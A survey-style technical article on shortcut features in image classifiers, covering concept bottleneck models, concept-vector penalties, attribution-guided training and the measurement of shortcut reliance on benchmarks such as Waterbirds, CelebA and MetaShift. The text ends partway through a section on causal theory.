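# Concept-Based Training and Shortcut Features in Image Classifiers: Methods, Measurement and Evidence

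## Shortcut features and concept-based training

An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture one label from a fixed list. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn their rules from a training set of pictures that people have labelled. The learned rules are not always the ones the developers intended. Concept-based guidance is a family of methods for influencing those rules. Developers name properties of the image that a person can recognise, such as a hooked beak or a tiny bulge in a retinal blood vessel, and then change the network or its training so that the output depends on those properties, or stops depending on others.

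The usual example is a classifier that sorts photographs of birds into waterbirds and landbirds. Most waterbirds in the training photographs have water behind them, and most landbirds have land, so a network can reach high accuracy by using the background alone. It will then label a gull on a lawn as a landbird. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues turned this example into a test dataset called Waterbirds in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019).

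The background here is a *shortcut feature*, an image feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of what defines the class. The statistical link between such a feature and the label is a *spurious correlation*, and it can fail when the classifier is deployed. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes two origins. Some spurious correlations exist in the world, since waterbirds do spend more time near water. Others arise from the way the pictures were collected, for instance if only the waterbird photographs carry a photographer's signature. Whether a correlation counts as spurious depends on the task. If the task were to sort pictures by habitat, the bird would be the shortcut, because the background shows the habitat directly.

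Two labels and two backgrounds make four combinations. A *group* is the set of images that share one combination of label and shortcut value, such as waterbirds on land. In *aligned* images the shortcut points to the right label, and in *conflicting* images it points to a wrong one. Aligned images usually make up most of the training set and of any test set from the same source, so a model can have a good average score while relying completely on the background.

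### Why training produces shortcuts

Ordinary training looks for the network weights $\theta$ that make the average error on the labels as small as possible:

$$\hat\theta=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(\theta;(x_i,y_i)\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is a picture, $y_i$ its label, and $\ell$ the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The formula does not measure which features a prediction is based on. If every waterbird in the training set had water behind it, a rule based on the bird and a rule based on the water would have the same loss. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) observes that two features that lower the loss equally are equally good choices for training. A few images that break this pattern change this less than one might expect, because a large network can also fit them by memorising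 them.

The term *shortcut learning* goes back to *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which defines it as learning a decision rule that passes standard tests but fails under harder conditions. The paper's toy example is a set of pictures in which stars always appear at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. At least three rules separate the two classes: shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. A simple network trained on these pictures learned position, and its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer matched the class. Testing it on new pictures from the same source could not have revealed this, because all three rules work equally well on them.

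Networks often learn a shortcut even when the same pictures contain the intended feature. Equal loss makes this possible but doesn't explain why it happens so often. Geirhos and colleagues point to the loss function and the optimisation. The most common classification loss does little to drive further learning once the network has a simple predictor, and gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps to lower the loss, is biased toward simple functions.

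How easily a network learns a feature depends partly on measurable properties of the image. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's *predictivity*, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its *availability*, which is how easily a network can extract it. In one experiment, each image contained a circle and a square, and the colour of each shape helped predict the label. A standard image network tended to rely on the larger shape's colour, even when it was the less reliable of the two. Linear models showed almost no such bias, but a single nonlinear layer was enough to produce it. Backgrounds are highly available in this sense because they fill much of most photographs.

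*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves, for a small case, that a network learns a shortcut before the true feature. The network has two layers, and its inputs are strings of plus and minus ones. The correct label depends on whether the first two entries differ, which no linear rule can express. The third entry is the shortcut. It equals the label in a fraction $1-\lambda$ of the examples (the aligned ones) and conflicts with it in the rest. The network learns the third entry first, and exponentially fast. It soon classifies the aligned examples with a wide margin, so their contribution to the gradient shrinks and the true feature stays suppressed. As the inputs grow longer, accuracy tends to one on aligned examples and to zero on conflicting ones, with about as much data as the network would need to learn the true rule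 if there were no shortcut. The theorem requires the share of conflicting examples to shrink toward zero. For a constant share, the paper gives only preliminary evidence, which suggests that the network eventually learns the true rule but also keeps the shortcut.

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) treats learning as compression, in which the aim is to minimize the combined length of two descriptions, one of the rule and one of the labels given the rule. With few images, a simple rule gives the shortest total, even after its exceptions are counted. As images accumulate, the exceptions take longer to describe, and eventually a more complex rule gives a shorter total. More of the same data can therefore stop a model from relying on a trivial shortcut, but only if the data contains enough exceptions. The theory also predicts that more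 data can instead lead a model to learn a complex but unreliable cue from the surroundings.

### Concepts and concept vectors

If the labels fit more than one rule, something else has to determine which rule the classifier learns. One option is to record the shortcut value of every training image and balance the groups. Concept-based guidance instead supplies information about concepts. A *concept* is a property of an image that a person can name and check, such as "hooked beak" or "microaneurysm" (the retinal bulge mentioned above). *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) adds two conditions, that many images share the concept and that it is directly relevant to the task. The relevance condition is too narrow here, because "water background" is also a concept, though an unwanted one.

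Several methods need to find a concept inside a network. A network processes a picture in layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, its activations. Write $z$ for the activations of a picture at some chosen layer. A *concept vector* is a direction $v$ in the space of these activations that corresponds to the presence of the concept. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced the standard recipe. To obtain a vector for "striped", one collects photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs, passes both through the network, and trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept vector is the normal of that classifier, the direction at right angles to its boundary. If $s(z)$ is the network's score for the class "zebra", then

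$$\langle\nabla s(z),v\rangle$$

measures how much the zebra score rises with a small step toward "striped". The concept needs no place among the labels. A few dozen example images can be enough to define it.

A simpler method subtracts the average activation of images without the concept from the average of those with it. The result can differ from the direction given by a linear classifier. Suppose a concept shifts only the first of two activations, while changes in lighting move both together. A linear classifier separates the examples best by subtracting the second activation from the first, which cancels the lighting but tilts the classifier's normal away from the concept's axis. The difference of means stays on that axis. Fel and colleagues distinguish between detecting a concept and identifying its direction, and the second matters when the aim is to change the network.

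Both methods are limited by the quality of their example images. If most of the pictures chosen for "water background" show waterbirds, the resulting vector mixes water with waterbird, and suppressing it will damage the feature the classifier should use. The usual precaution is to take all examples from one class, as *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes. Concepts are harder to separate in medical images because lesions tend to occur together. In *In-hoc Concept Representations to Regularise Deep Learning in Medical Imaging*, Corbetta, Six Dijkstra and colleagues (2025) therefore make their own examples. They paste patches with a given lesion onto healthy retinal images, and make counterexamples by pasting healthy patches in the same way, so that the lesion is the main difference between the two sets.

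### Four ways of using concepts

In a *concept bottleneck model* (CBM) the label prediction has to pass through the concepts. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write it as $f(g(x))$: the network $g$ turns the picture $x$ into $k$ concept scores, and $f$ predicts the label from those scores alone. Each training image needs concept labels $c_{ij}$ besides its class label. The joint version trains both parts at once by minimising

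$$\sum_i\Big[L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)),y_i\big)+\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{k}L_C\big(g_j(x_i),c_{ij}\big)\Big]$$

where $L_Y$ is the error on the label, $L_C$ the error on a concept, and $\lambda$ the weight of the concepts. As $\lambda$ goes to zero, this becomes ordinary training. Two other versions train $g$ on the concepts alone. The sequential version then fits $f$ to the predicted scores, and the independent version fits it to the true concept labels. The design assumes that the concepts contain everything in the picture that bears on the label, as Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *What's in the Bottle?*, spell out. When they do not, accuracy suffers, or the scores come to carry extra information besides the concepts they are named after, which the literature calls leakage.

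Few real datasets have concept labels for every image. The *post-hoc CBM* of Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, does without them by starting from a network that someone has already trained. It leaves that network unchanged and computes a score for each concept by projecting the activations onto the concept vector $v_j$:

$$g_j(x)=\frac{\langle z,v_j\rangle}{\lVert v_j\rVert^2}$$

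A sparse linear predictor $f$ then maps the concept scores $g(x)$ to the label. Since $f$ is linear, a user can read the weight of each concept and set the weight of an unwanted concept to zero. The example images used to find the concept vectors can come from another dataset. With a network such as CLIP, which embeds images and text in the same space, the embedding of the word "stripes" can serve as the vector. If the concept list is too limited for the task, a *hybrid post-hoc CBM* adds a second predictor $r$ that uses the full activations $z$, so the output becomes $f(g(x))+r(z)$. This residual predictor is trained last, with the concept part held fixed. It restores accuracy, but it also lets the model use information that bypasses the concepts, including shortcut features.

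Other methods keep an ordinary classifier and add a term to its loss. Corbetta and colleagues pull the activations toward the wanted concepts. Let $\Pi z$ be the projection of the activations onto the space that the wanted concept vectors span. The added term is

$$1-\frac{\langle z,\Pi z\rangle}{\lVert z\rVert\,\lVert\Pi z\rVert}$$

and it reaches zero when the activations lie entirely in that space. It does not check that the right concept is present in the right picture, which is why the main training set needs no concept labels. A *reliance penalty* works from the other side. Fel and colleagues take the sensitivity that Kim and colleagues had used for explanation, square it, and add its average to the loss:

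$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\langle\nabla s(z),v\rangle^2\big]$$

with $v$ the vector of an unwanted concept. The network may go on encoding the background, but its output should no longer change along $v$. If the score is a linear function $\langle w,z\rangle+b$, the penalty vanishes exactly when $w$ is at right angles to $v$. Training also moves the activations, so a vector that was right at the start can go out of date, and both groups consider recomputing it along the way.

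A last approach works on the image plane. An attribution map assigns to each part of a picture a number for its influence on the output. In a forerunner that involved no concepts, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, had people mark irrelevant pixels and penalised the squared gradient of the network's log-probabilities there. Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein (2026), in *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning*, replace the hand-made marks with concepts. A language model proposes parts such as "long beak" and "wings" for each class, and a segmentation model finds the region $S$ of the picture that shows them. With $\Phi_p$ for the attribution at point $p$, between 0 and 1, the added loss is

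$$-\frac{a}{|S|}\sum_{p\in S}\log\Phi_p\;-\;\frac{b}{|\bar S|}\sum_{p\in\bar S}\log(1-\Phi_p)$$

where $\bar S$ is the rest of the picture and $a$ and $b$ are weights. The loss falls as attribution moves into the concept regions and out of everything else. A further term holds the network to its original predictions, because without it the maps improve while accuracy collapses. Elisha and colleagues also allow concepts outside the object, and one of their examples is water as evidence for a duck. In the bird classifier above, that is precisely the shortcut. The method enforces whatever list it receives.

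### The hypothesis and the main doubt

All these designs rest on the hypothesis that a classifier forced to use named concepts has less opportunity to use shortcuts. Koh and colleagues give a reason why this might hold for bottleneck models. Many species have a hooked beak, and if each species has its own typical background, hooked beaks appear in front of many backgrounds. The background then predicts the concept less well than it predicts the species, so a network trained on the concept gains less from using the background. The argument depends on concepts that are shared across classes. In a dataset with only two classes, waterbirds and landbirds, "webbed feet" would correlate with water almost as strongly as the label does. Koh and colleagues do not expect an arbitrary set of concepts to help.

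The main doubt is that the concept scores may themselves come from the shortcut. A CBM's concept predictor is a neural network trained to minimise average error on concept labels, so it can learn to rely on the background for the same reasons an ordinary classifier does. It will then predict "webbed feet" when the picture merely contains water. High concept accuracy does not rule this out. Koh and colleagues concede in a footnote that a model can achieve it through spurious correlations if the validation images share the skew of the training images.

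Sinha and Zhang cite two studies that suggest concept predictions may rely on shortcuts. In one, attribution maps for individual concepts covered background as well as the relevant part of the object. In the other, bottleneck models still returned confident values for a concept after researchers masked the part of the image that showed it. The masking result may not indicate a shortcut in the sense used here, because a network could infer a hidden beak from the visible wings. The maps are more troubling, although they don't measure how much the score depends on the areas they highlight.

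The other designs have similar problems. A post-hoc CBM inherits whatever its underlying network encodes, and a concept vector computed from badly chosen examples can point partly toward the shortcut. A reliance penalty acts only on the listed concepts. Tying attribution to regions does not help when the shortcut lies inside the region, such as the colour cast of a particular hospital's camera, which covers both lesion and healthy tissue. In each case, the concept and the shortcut can be distinguished only on images where they disagree.

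## How reliance on a shortcut is measured

Images in which the shortcut conflicts with the correct label are rare in ordinary test sets, so researchers count the errors on them separately or create more of them. Researchers also measure reliance by examining the network itself. These measures can lead to different conclusions about the same model, and the size of a reported gain depends partly on which one a study uses.

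### Accuracy and the mix of test images

Take a test set in which 95% of the images are aligned and 5% are conflicting. Model A classifies 98% of the aligned images correctly but only 10% of the conflicting ones. Model B reaches 90% and 80%. Write $a$ for accuracy on aligned images, $c$ for accuracy on conflicting images and $q$ for the share of aligned images in the test set. Average accuracy is then

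$$\mathrm{Acc}(q)=q\,a+(1-q)\,c$$

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, 95% of images aligned | 93.6% | 89.5% |
| Average accuracy, 50% aligned | 54.0% | 85.0% |
| Average accuracy, 5% aligned | 14.4% | 80.5% |
| Worst-group accuracy | 10% | 80% |

The last row assumes that accuracy is the same in both aligned groups and the same in both conflicting groups. Model A has the higher average when more than about 90% of the test images are aligned (the exact threshold is 70/78), and model B has the higher average below that share.

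Average accuracy is the right measure if the images classified in use will have the same mix as the test set. A developer sure of that might reasonably prefer model A. The survey *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) notes that spurious correlations can provide useful context in some settings, and that existing methods raise worst-group accuracy but lower average accuracy. But the average alone does not determine $a$ and $c$, so it can't be used to predict accuracy under a different mix.

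*Worst-group accuracy* is the lowest accuracy on any group:

$$\min_{g}\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\mathbf{1}[\hat y_i=y_i]$$

$n_g$ is the number of test images in group $g$, $\hat y_i$ is the predicted label, and the bracket equals 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 if it is wrong. With ordinary training on Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues measured an accuracy of 97.3% on average and 60.0% in the worst group, a gap of 37 percentage points. The same network classified the training images correctly in every group, including the exceptions to the shortcut, so the measure only works on images held back from training.

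Worst-group accuracy can be low even when the classifier does not rely on a shortcut, because the group may contain harder images or belong to a rare class that the classifier seldom predicts. The gap between average and worst-group accuracy has the same weakness, and it also shrinks when accuracy falls on the better groups. For example, a classifier that guesses uniformly at random has no gap.

Both measures also require a list of shortcuts and a label for each one on every test image. The number of groups grows quickly as shortcuts are added. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) did not use worst-group accuracy for a collection of skin-lesion photographs because its seven known artefacts, such as rulers and gel bubbles, produce $2^7$ groups. A model may also replace a listed shortcut with an unlisted one, in which case its worst-group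 accuracy rises even though it still relies on a shortcut. *The Clever Hans Mirage* describes this as a problem with all benchmarks that use group labels.

A *neutral test set* removes the link between shortcut and label, and a *reversed test set* inverts it. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) used both. In one task, a network had to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. The researchers chose the training images so that 95% showed either a man with fluid or a woman without. They scored the network by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 50%. With ordinary training, the network scored 79% on the dataset's own test images, 79% on a neutral set and 46% on a reversed set. When the researchers balanced the groups by drawing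 the rare combinations more often, the scores were 88%, 88% and 84%.

The neutral score of 79% does not show by itself that the network relies on a shortcut, because a network without one could get the same score on a harder task. Only the comparison with 88% shows how much the shortcut lowered accuracy. A score on a reversed set is less ambiguous, because a network that merely lacks skill scores around chance, while one that follows the shortcut can score far below it, as model A does with 14.4%. However, the reversed score is too pessimistic if the link between the shortcut and the class weakens or disappears in use but does not reverse.

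A neutral test set can either include the shortcut equally often with each label or leave it out, and the choice can affect the result. In a second task, Müller and Berens planted a faint filter pattern in retinal scans, mostly in those with drusen, which are deposits under the retina. An ordinarily trained model had an AUROC of 99% on scans without the filter, 92% when half the scans had it regardless of label, and 74% on a reversed set. AUROC depends only on the order of the scans' scores. If the filter adds a fixed amount to a scan's score, removing it from every scan lowers all the scores equally without changing their order. AUROC on a test set without the filter therefore cannot reveal this kind of reliance.

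These results all hold for one strength of the training correlation. A sweep repeats the training at several strengths. *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (2021) uses training sets of 2,000 everyday photographs. In every set, the object to recognise and a second, irrelevant object each appear in half of the photographs, so only the correlation between them changes. The share of photographs with the irrelevant object that also contain the main one ranges from 2.5% to 97.5%, and at 50% there is no correlation.

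Müller and Berens found that the benefit of corrective methods depends heavily on the strength of the correlation, and that this relationship differs between tasks. On handwritten digits, where the shortcut was stroke thickness, no method improved substantially on ordinary training until the correlation exceeded 85%. At 98%, the best methods gained 25 to 30 points. On the chest X-rays, several methods already helped between 70% and 85%. A study that tests a method only at 98% can therefore report a much larger gain than one that tests the same method at 90%. Testing at several strengths requires training a new network for each one, so it can assess a training procedure but not a finished classifier.

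### Changing only the shortcut

Comparing aligned with conflicting images assumes that they are otherwise equally difficult. A *swap test* avoids this assumption by using each picture twice, once as it is and once with a different shortcut value. Fel and colleagues describe reliance in these terms: a bird classifier should give the same label when only the background changes. If $x_i'$ is the picture $x_i$ with its shortcut changed, the share of changed predictions is

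$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[\hat y(x_i)\neq\hat y(x_i')\big]$$

The test needs no labels, and it can detect changes in predictions that don't show up in accuracy. Suppose the conflicting images in the worked example were made by giving the aligned images new backgrounds. Model A's accuracy falls from 98% to 10%, so its prediction must have changed on at least 88% of the images. Model B's accuracy falls from 90% to 80%, so its prediction must have changed on at least 10%, but the figure could be as high as 30% because the new backgrounds may have corrected some errors while causing others.

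A prediction may change because the network responds to the edges left by cutting out a bird and pasting it elsewhere, rather than to the new background. One control is to paste the bird onto another background of the same kind and count how many predictions change. An unchanged prediction does not rule out reliance on the background, since the score may have moved a long way without crossing the boundary between the labels.

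Unlike a hospital tag, which is easy to add or remove, a patient's sex can't simply be cut out of an X-ray. Generative models can edit such features, but they may change something else as well. *RoentMod* (2025), which presents a model for editing chest X-rays, criticises an earlier approach because it hallucinated content and no radiologists had evaluated its images.

In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) masked the clinically relevant regions of chest X-rays and retinal photographs and tested how well convolutional networks could still classify them. A network that recognises a lung disease without seeing the lungs must be using other information in the image. Researchers do not need to guess the shortcut before running this test, and Sourget and colleagues used it to find a possible spurious correlation in Chákşu, a dataset for diagnosing glaucoma. However,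 the network may be using legitimate evidence, because a disease can leave signs outside the masked region. The outline of a mask can also reveal the size of the organ underneath. For comparison, the researchers asked a radiology resident to interpret the masked X-rays.

### Images from another source

An *external test set* comes from a source, such as another hospital, that contributed nothing to training. It resembles actual use more closely than any of the constructed sets. Researchers usually report the drop in accuracy, $\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{internal}}-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{external}}$, and often suspect a shortcut when the drop is large. But the other hospital may also have different scanners, sicker patients, or doctors who use different diagnostic criteria, so the two accuracies alone are not enough to determine how much of the drop, if any, comes from a shortcut.

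An external test can also miss a shortcut. If the training and test hospitals both X-ray their sickest patients in bed, a network that relies on recognising bedside images will do well at both.

Internal and external results can differ even after researchers have identified and corrected a shortcut. In *On Mitigating Shortcut Learning for Fair Chest X-Ray Classification Under Distribution Shift*, Yang et al. (2023) applied five corrective methods to classifiers for four diseases, with patients' demographic characteristics as the suspected shortcut. The methods could reduce performance differences between patient groups on the original data, but the improvement often disappeared at five external hospitals.

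### Attribution maps and planted artefacts

Group accuracies and swap tests require a shortcut that someone has already named. An attribution map may help to find one that nobody suspected. The simplest score is the share of the attribution that falls on the object. With $\Phi_p$ for the attribution at point $p$ and $S$ for the region the object covers, it is

$$\frac{\sum_{p\in S}\Phi_p}{\sum_{p}\Phi_p}$$

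The share of attribution that falls on the object depends on the object's size. If a bird fills 30% of the picture, a map with evenly spread attribution scores 0.3. The score is also poor evidence for methods that train on the maps, such as concept-guided fine-tuning, because these methods optimise much the same quantity.

A more serious problem is that a map may depend little on the network. *RoentMod* cites studies in which maps stayed nearly identical after researchers randomised the network's weights. These maps follow patterns in the picture, such as edges, and cannot show what the network has learned.

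*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) contains a more favourable result. In its training set, all birds appeared against the sky and all dogs in front of a bamboo forest. The attribution maps resembled a reference map of the background, with similarity scores between 0.78 and 0.98 on a scale where 1 means identical. The close match is less impressive because the reference map was weighted by the attribution for the background alone. In the user study, people who saw the maps still did not convincingly reject the faulty classifier.

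Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, tested whether explanation methods detect planted shortcuts in chest X-rays. They trained networks to recognise an enlarged heart in images from CheXpert, a large public collection, and planted one of three artefacts: a hospital tag in the lower left corner, bright vertical lines, or a slanted occlusion across the lower part of the image. They added the artefact to 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the positive training images, left the negative ones untouched, and used the same percentage in the test set. Test scores rose with the percentage and were almost perfect at 100%, so the most contaminated networks would have looked best on this score alone.

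Sun and colleagues compared six ways of producing maps. Five explain an ordinary network after training. The sixth, Attri-Net, is a classifier that first generates a map for each disease and then bases its prediction on the map. Their main score, confounder sensitivity, is

$$\mathrm{CS}=\frac{|T\cap C|}{|C|}$$

where $C$ is the set of pixels the artefact affects and $T$ is the tenth of all pixels with the highest attribution. A second score compares the maps for the same X-ray with and without the artefact, which should differ if the network relies on it. Both scores use only images in which adding the artefact changes the prediction, at most 100 per condition. The researchers thus ran a swap test first, so that they knew the network relied on the artefact in every image they scored.

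Attri-Net and SHAP came closest to the ideal. SHAP, which estimates how much each patch of an image contributes to the output, detected the small tag extremely well but the bright lines poorly. Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to size, since a single patch is more likely to cover the whole tag than a whole line. Methods that use the network's gradients performed poorly. Guided Backpropagation, for example, had similar sensitivity whether or not the training images had contained the artefact, so it is useless for telling a contaminated network from a clean one.

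These results support using SHAP or Attri-Net for a first inspection, but they do not show that a doctor would find an unknown shortcut, because Sun and colleagues knew where the artefact was and left studies with people to future work. They also cite an earlier study of hand and knee X-rays in which four gradient-based methods were ineffective at identifying spurious correlations. A random map gets an average sensitivity score of 0.1, and the score cannot reach 1 if the artefact covers more than a tenth of the image. In some conditions with 100% contamination no prediction changed, so there are no scores for the networks whose training data most favoured reliance on the artefact.

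### Probes

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to predict the shortcut from a network's activations. Write $h$ for the probe, $z_i$ for the activations of image $i$ and $u_i$ for its shortcut value. The probe's accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[h(z_i)=u_i]$$

and if both shortcut values are equally common, 50% is chance. High accuracy means that the network encodes the shortcut, and leaves open whether the output depends on it. Suppose the activations consist of two numbers, one for the bird and one for the background, and the score uses only the number for the bird. A probe can then read off the background perfectly, yet swapping the background never changes the prediction.

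In a similar case, Müller and Berens divided each network's final layer into one part for the task and another for the shortcut, and probed the task part by comparing each image with its 30 nearest neighbours. On the digits, the probe recovered the shortcut, stroke thickness, with 80% accuracy after ordinary training and 84% after they balanced the groups. AUROC on the reversed test set rose from 88% to 97%, so the network relied on the shortcut much less while encoding it at least as clearly as before.

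Probes can also reveal differences between networks that perform alike. On the chest X-rays, balancing alone gave a reversed AUROC of 84%, and adding a penalty on the statistical dependence between the two parts of the layer gave 85%. The probe recovered the patient's sex with 67% accuracy after balancing alone and 54% with the penalty. Müller and Berens regard this as a difference in quality that classification scores don't reflect. This difference could matter if someone later retrains the last layer for another purpose, but the difference in the current classifier's performance is negligible.

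A probe's failure to find the shortcut is also weak evidence, because a different kind of probe might find it. Fel and colleagues report that a quadratic probe can recover traces of a concept after linear methods have been used to remove it from the activations.

### Waterbirds, CelebA and MetaShift

Measuring worst-group accuracy requires a dataset with group labels, and three such datasets recur in this literature. To make Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues cut birds out of photographs in the Caltech-UCSD collection and placed them on backgrounds from Places, a collection of scenes, usually with waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land. Because the images are composites, researchers can easily swap the backgrounds, but the images are less natural than ordinary photographs. The dataset also has a single, known shortcut, the background,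 with only two values, land and water.

CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities' faces. Sagawa and colleagues turned it into a shortcut dataset by using hair colour, blond or dark, as the label and gender as the shortcut. Blond men make up 1,387 of the 162,770 training images, less than 1%. Ordinary training reached 94.8% accuracy on average and 41.1% in the worst group. Gender affects the whole face, so it can't be swapped by simple cutting and pasting, and masks of it make little sense.

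MetaShift uses unaltered photographs of cats and dogs, with the cats mostly indoors and the dogs mostly outdoors. Enouen and Galhotra use a version that draws on the COCO photo collection and has 2,738 training images. Another version draws on the Visual Genome collection. Scores from different versions are not directly comparable.

Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, examined whether such datasets are suitable for ranking methods. They ask whether ordinary training does worse on some groups, whether different methods get different scores, and whether datasets that pose a similar problem rank the methods similarly. To decide how similar two problems are, they compute

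$$K=\log\frac{P(Y\mid X,M_{\text{reweighted}})}{P(Y\mid X,M_{\text{ordinary}})}$$

where $X$ and $Y$ are the test images and labels of the worst group. The reweighted model has the same design as the ordinary one, but in its training each image counts in inverse proportion to the size of its group. A high $K$ means that the correct labels become much more probable once training discourages the shortcut. As a check, Bell and colleagues added noise to the backgrounds of Waterbirds, and $K$ fell. Noise on the birds raised it.

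CelebA has a $K$ of 2.39, Waterbirds 1.32 and MetaShift 0.18. With ordinary training, the standard deviation of accuracy between groups is 10 points on MetaShift and 13 on Waterbirds, but MetaShift's low $K$ suggests that the indoor or outdoor setting explains little of its variation. The 22 methods in the comparison score much alike on MetaShift, with a standard deviation of 3 points in worst-group accuracy, so small gains there are weak evidence that a method is better. The standard deviation on CelebA is 14 points, which makes it a sensitive test. But Bell and colleagues argue that nobody should use CelebA as a benchmark, because its binary gender labels, assigned by outside annotators, reinforce views that could harm non-binary and gender-nonconforming people.

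The best method often differs between datasets. In published scores that Bell and colleagues reanalysed, worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds and CelebA are only mildly correlated, and those on Waterbirds and NICO++, a dataset of objects in varied contexts, are negatively correlated. Deep Feature Reweighting, which retrains a network's last layer on a small balanced set, was best on Waterbirds and second worst on NICO++. This is partly reasonable, since NICO++ has a negative $K$ and hardly tests for the shortcut. But in Bell and colleagues' own runs a different method, LISA, came first on Waterbirds, so the ranking is not entirely stable even within one dataset.

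They advise practitioners to compute $K$ for their own dataset and use the method that performed best on the benchmark with the closest $K$. This gave the best or joint best result on five of eight datasets, but on MetaShift it did almost eight points worse than averaging over the valid benchmarks. Computing $K$ also requires group labels, which practitioners often lack.

More recent studies show the same instability. Enouen and Galhotra trained two kinds of concept-based classifier and measured their worst-group accuracy before any correction. PIP-Net, which bases its labels on image patches it has learned to recognise, scored 71.9% on Waterbirds and 52.4% on MetaShift. A post-hoc CBM scored 25.8% and 84.5%. The ranking of the two models therefore reverses between datasets, with a wide gap on each. The models also use different underlying networks, so the concept design may not be the cause.

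Müller and Berens found a similar pattern for adversarial training, which penalises a network if a second classifier can predict the shortcut from the network's activations. Adversarial training reached 93% on the reversed retinal scans, slightly more than balancing the groups (90%), but only 64% on the reversed chest X-rays, against 84% for balancing.

### Validation data and small groups

Developers usually train many versions of a model, with different learning rates, penalty weights or stopping times, and keep the one that scores best on a validation set. The measure used to pick that version can determine the method's test result. Suppose A and B are two versions trained with the same method, and A has the higher average accuracy on a validation set with 95% aligned images. Developers who select by average accuracy keep A, and the method scores 14.4% on the reversed test set. If they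 select by worst-group accuracy instead, they keep B, and the method scores 80.5%.

Tuning on data that contains the shortcut favors models that use it, just as training on such data does. Tuning on worst-group accuracy avoids this but requires group labels for the validation images. A method that trains without group labels still depends on them if its developers chose its settings using worst-group accuracy.

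Training settings also affect the baseline. In Sagawa and colleagues' experiments on Waterbirds, ordinary training had a worst-group accuracy of 60.0% when run to convergence with standard settings, 21.3% with a strong penalty on large weights, and 6.7% when stopped early. Average accuracy stayed between 93.8% and 97.3% in all three cases. Their method, group DRO, which minimises the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss, reached 86.0% with early stopping. That is 79 points above ordinary training with early stopping, but 26 points above ordinary training with standard settings.

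Many evaluations make model selection easier than it would be in practice. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender point out that researchers introducing new methods often validate on data with plenty of conflicting images, because they curated the data or had a very large dataset. Delzer and Bender instead kept the data scarce and the correlation strong in the validation set too, and found that model selection and tuning became unreliable with so few conflicting images.

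They also tried replacing recorded group labels with labels from an automatic tool that clusters attribution maps, but the tool had trouble with complex features and very small groups. In their comparison, methods that use explanations of the network generally did better than the alternatives. Earlier independent comparisons had often produced mixed results and sometimes found ordinary training just as good.

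The difficulty with small groups is partly plain sampling error. A validation set of 500 images with 5% conflicting images contains 25 of them. If the model classifies 14 correctly, its accuracy on them is 56%, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.56\times0.44}{25}}\approx 0.10$$

or about 10 points. An approximate 95% confidence interval runs from 37% to 75%. Halving the error takes four times as many images.

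Picking the lowest or highest of several noisy figures adds a bias. If a model has a true accuracy of 80% in each of four groups, and each group has 25 test images, the lowest of the four measured accuracies will be about 72% on average. Choosing the version of a model with the highest measured accuracy biases that figure upward. Among twenty versions that all have a true accuracy of 56%, the best would score about 74% on average on 25 images if their errors were independent. Versions tested on the same images tend to make the same mistakes, so the real effect is smaller, but the developers' choice may still depend largely on chance.

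Results vary between training runs. When Enouen and Galhotra retrained a post-hoc CBM on reweighted Waterbirds images, its worst-group accuracy averaged 55.6% over six debugging sessions, with a standard deviation of 15.2 points. With that much spread and so few runs, a ten-point difference between two methods could easily be due to chance.

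## What theory says about when concept labels remove a shortcut

A classifier that receives the correct value of every listed concept can still rely on a shortcut if the list omits something that helps determine the label. Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025) analyse this situation with a simple causal model in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*. Known, measured concepts $C$ and unmeasured causes $U$ both influence the label $Y$. The shortcut $S$ does not influence $Y$ but correlates with $C$, $U$ or both in the training data. In a bird classifier, $C$ might be beak shape, $U$ posture and $S$ the background.

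The design resembles a hybrid post-hoc CBM. A concept predictor supplies $C$, a pre-trained network supplies further features that include both $U$ and $S$, and a linear layer combines them:

$$\hat Y=w_C C+w_U U+w_S S$$

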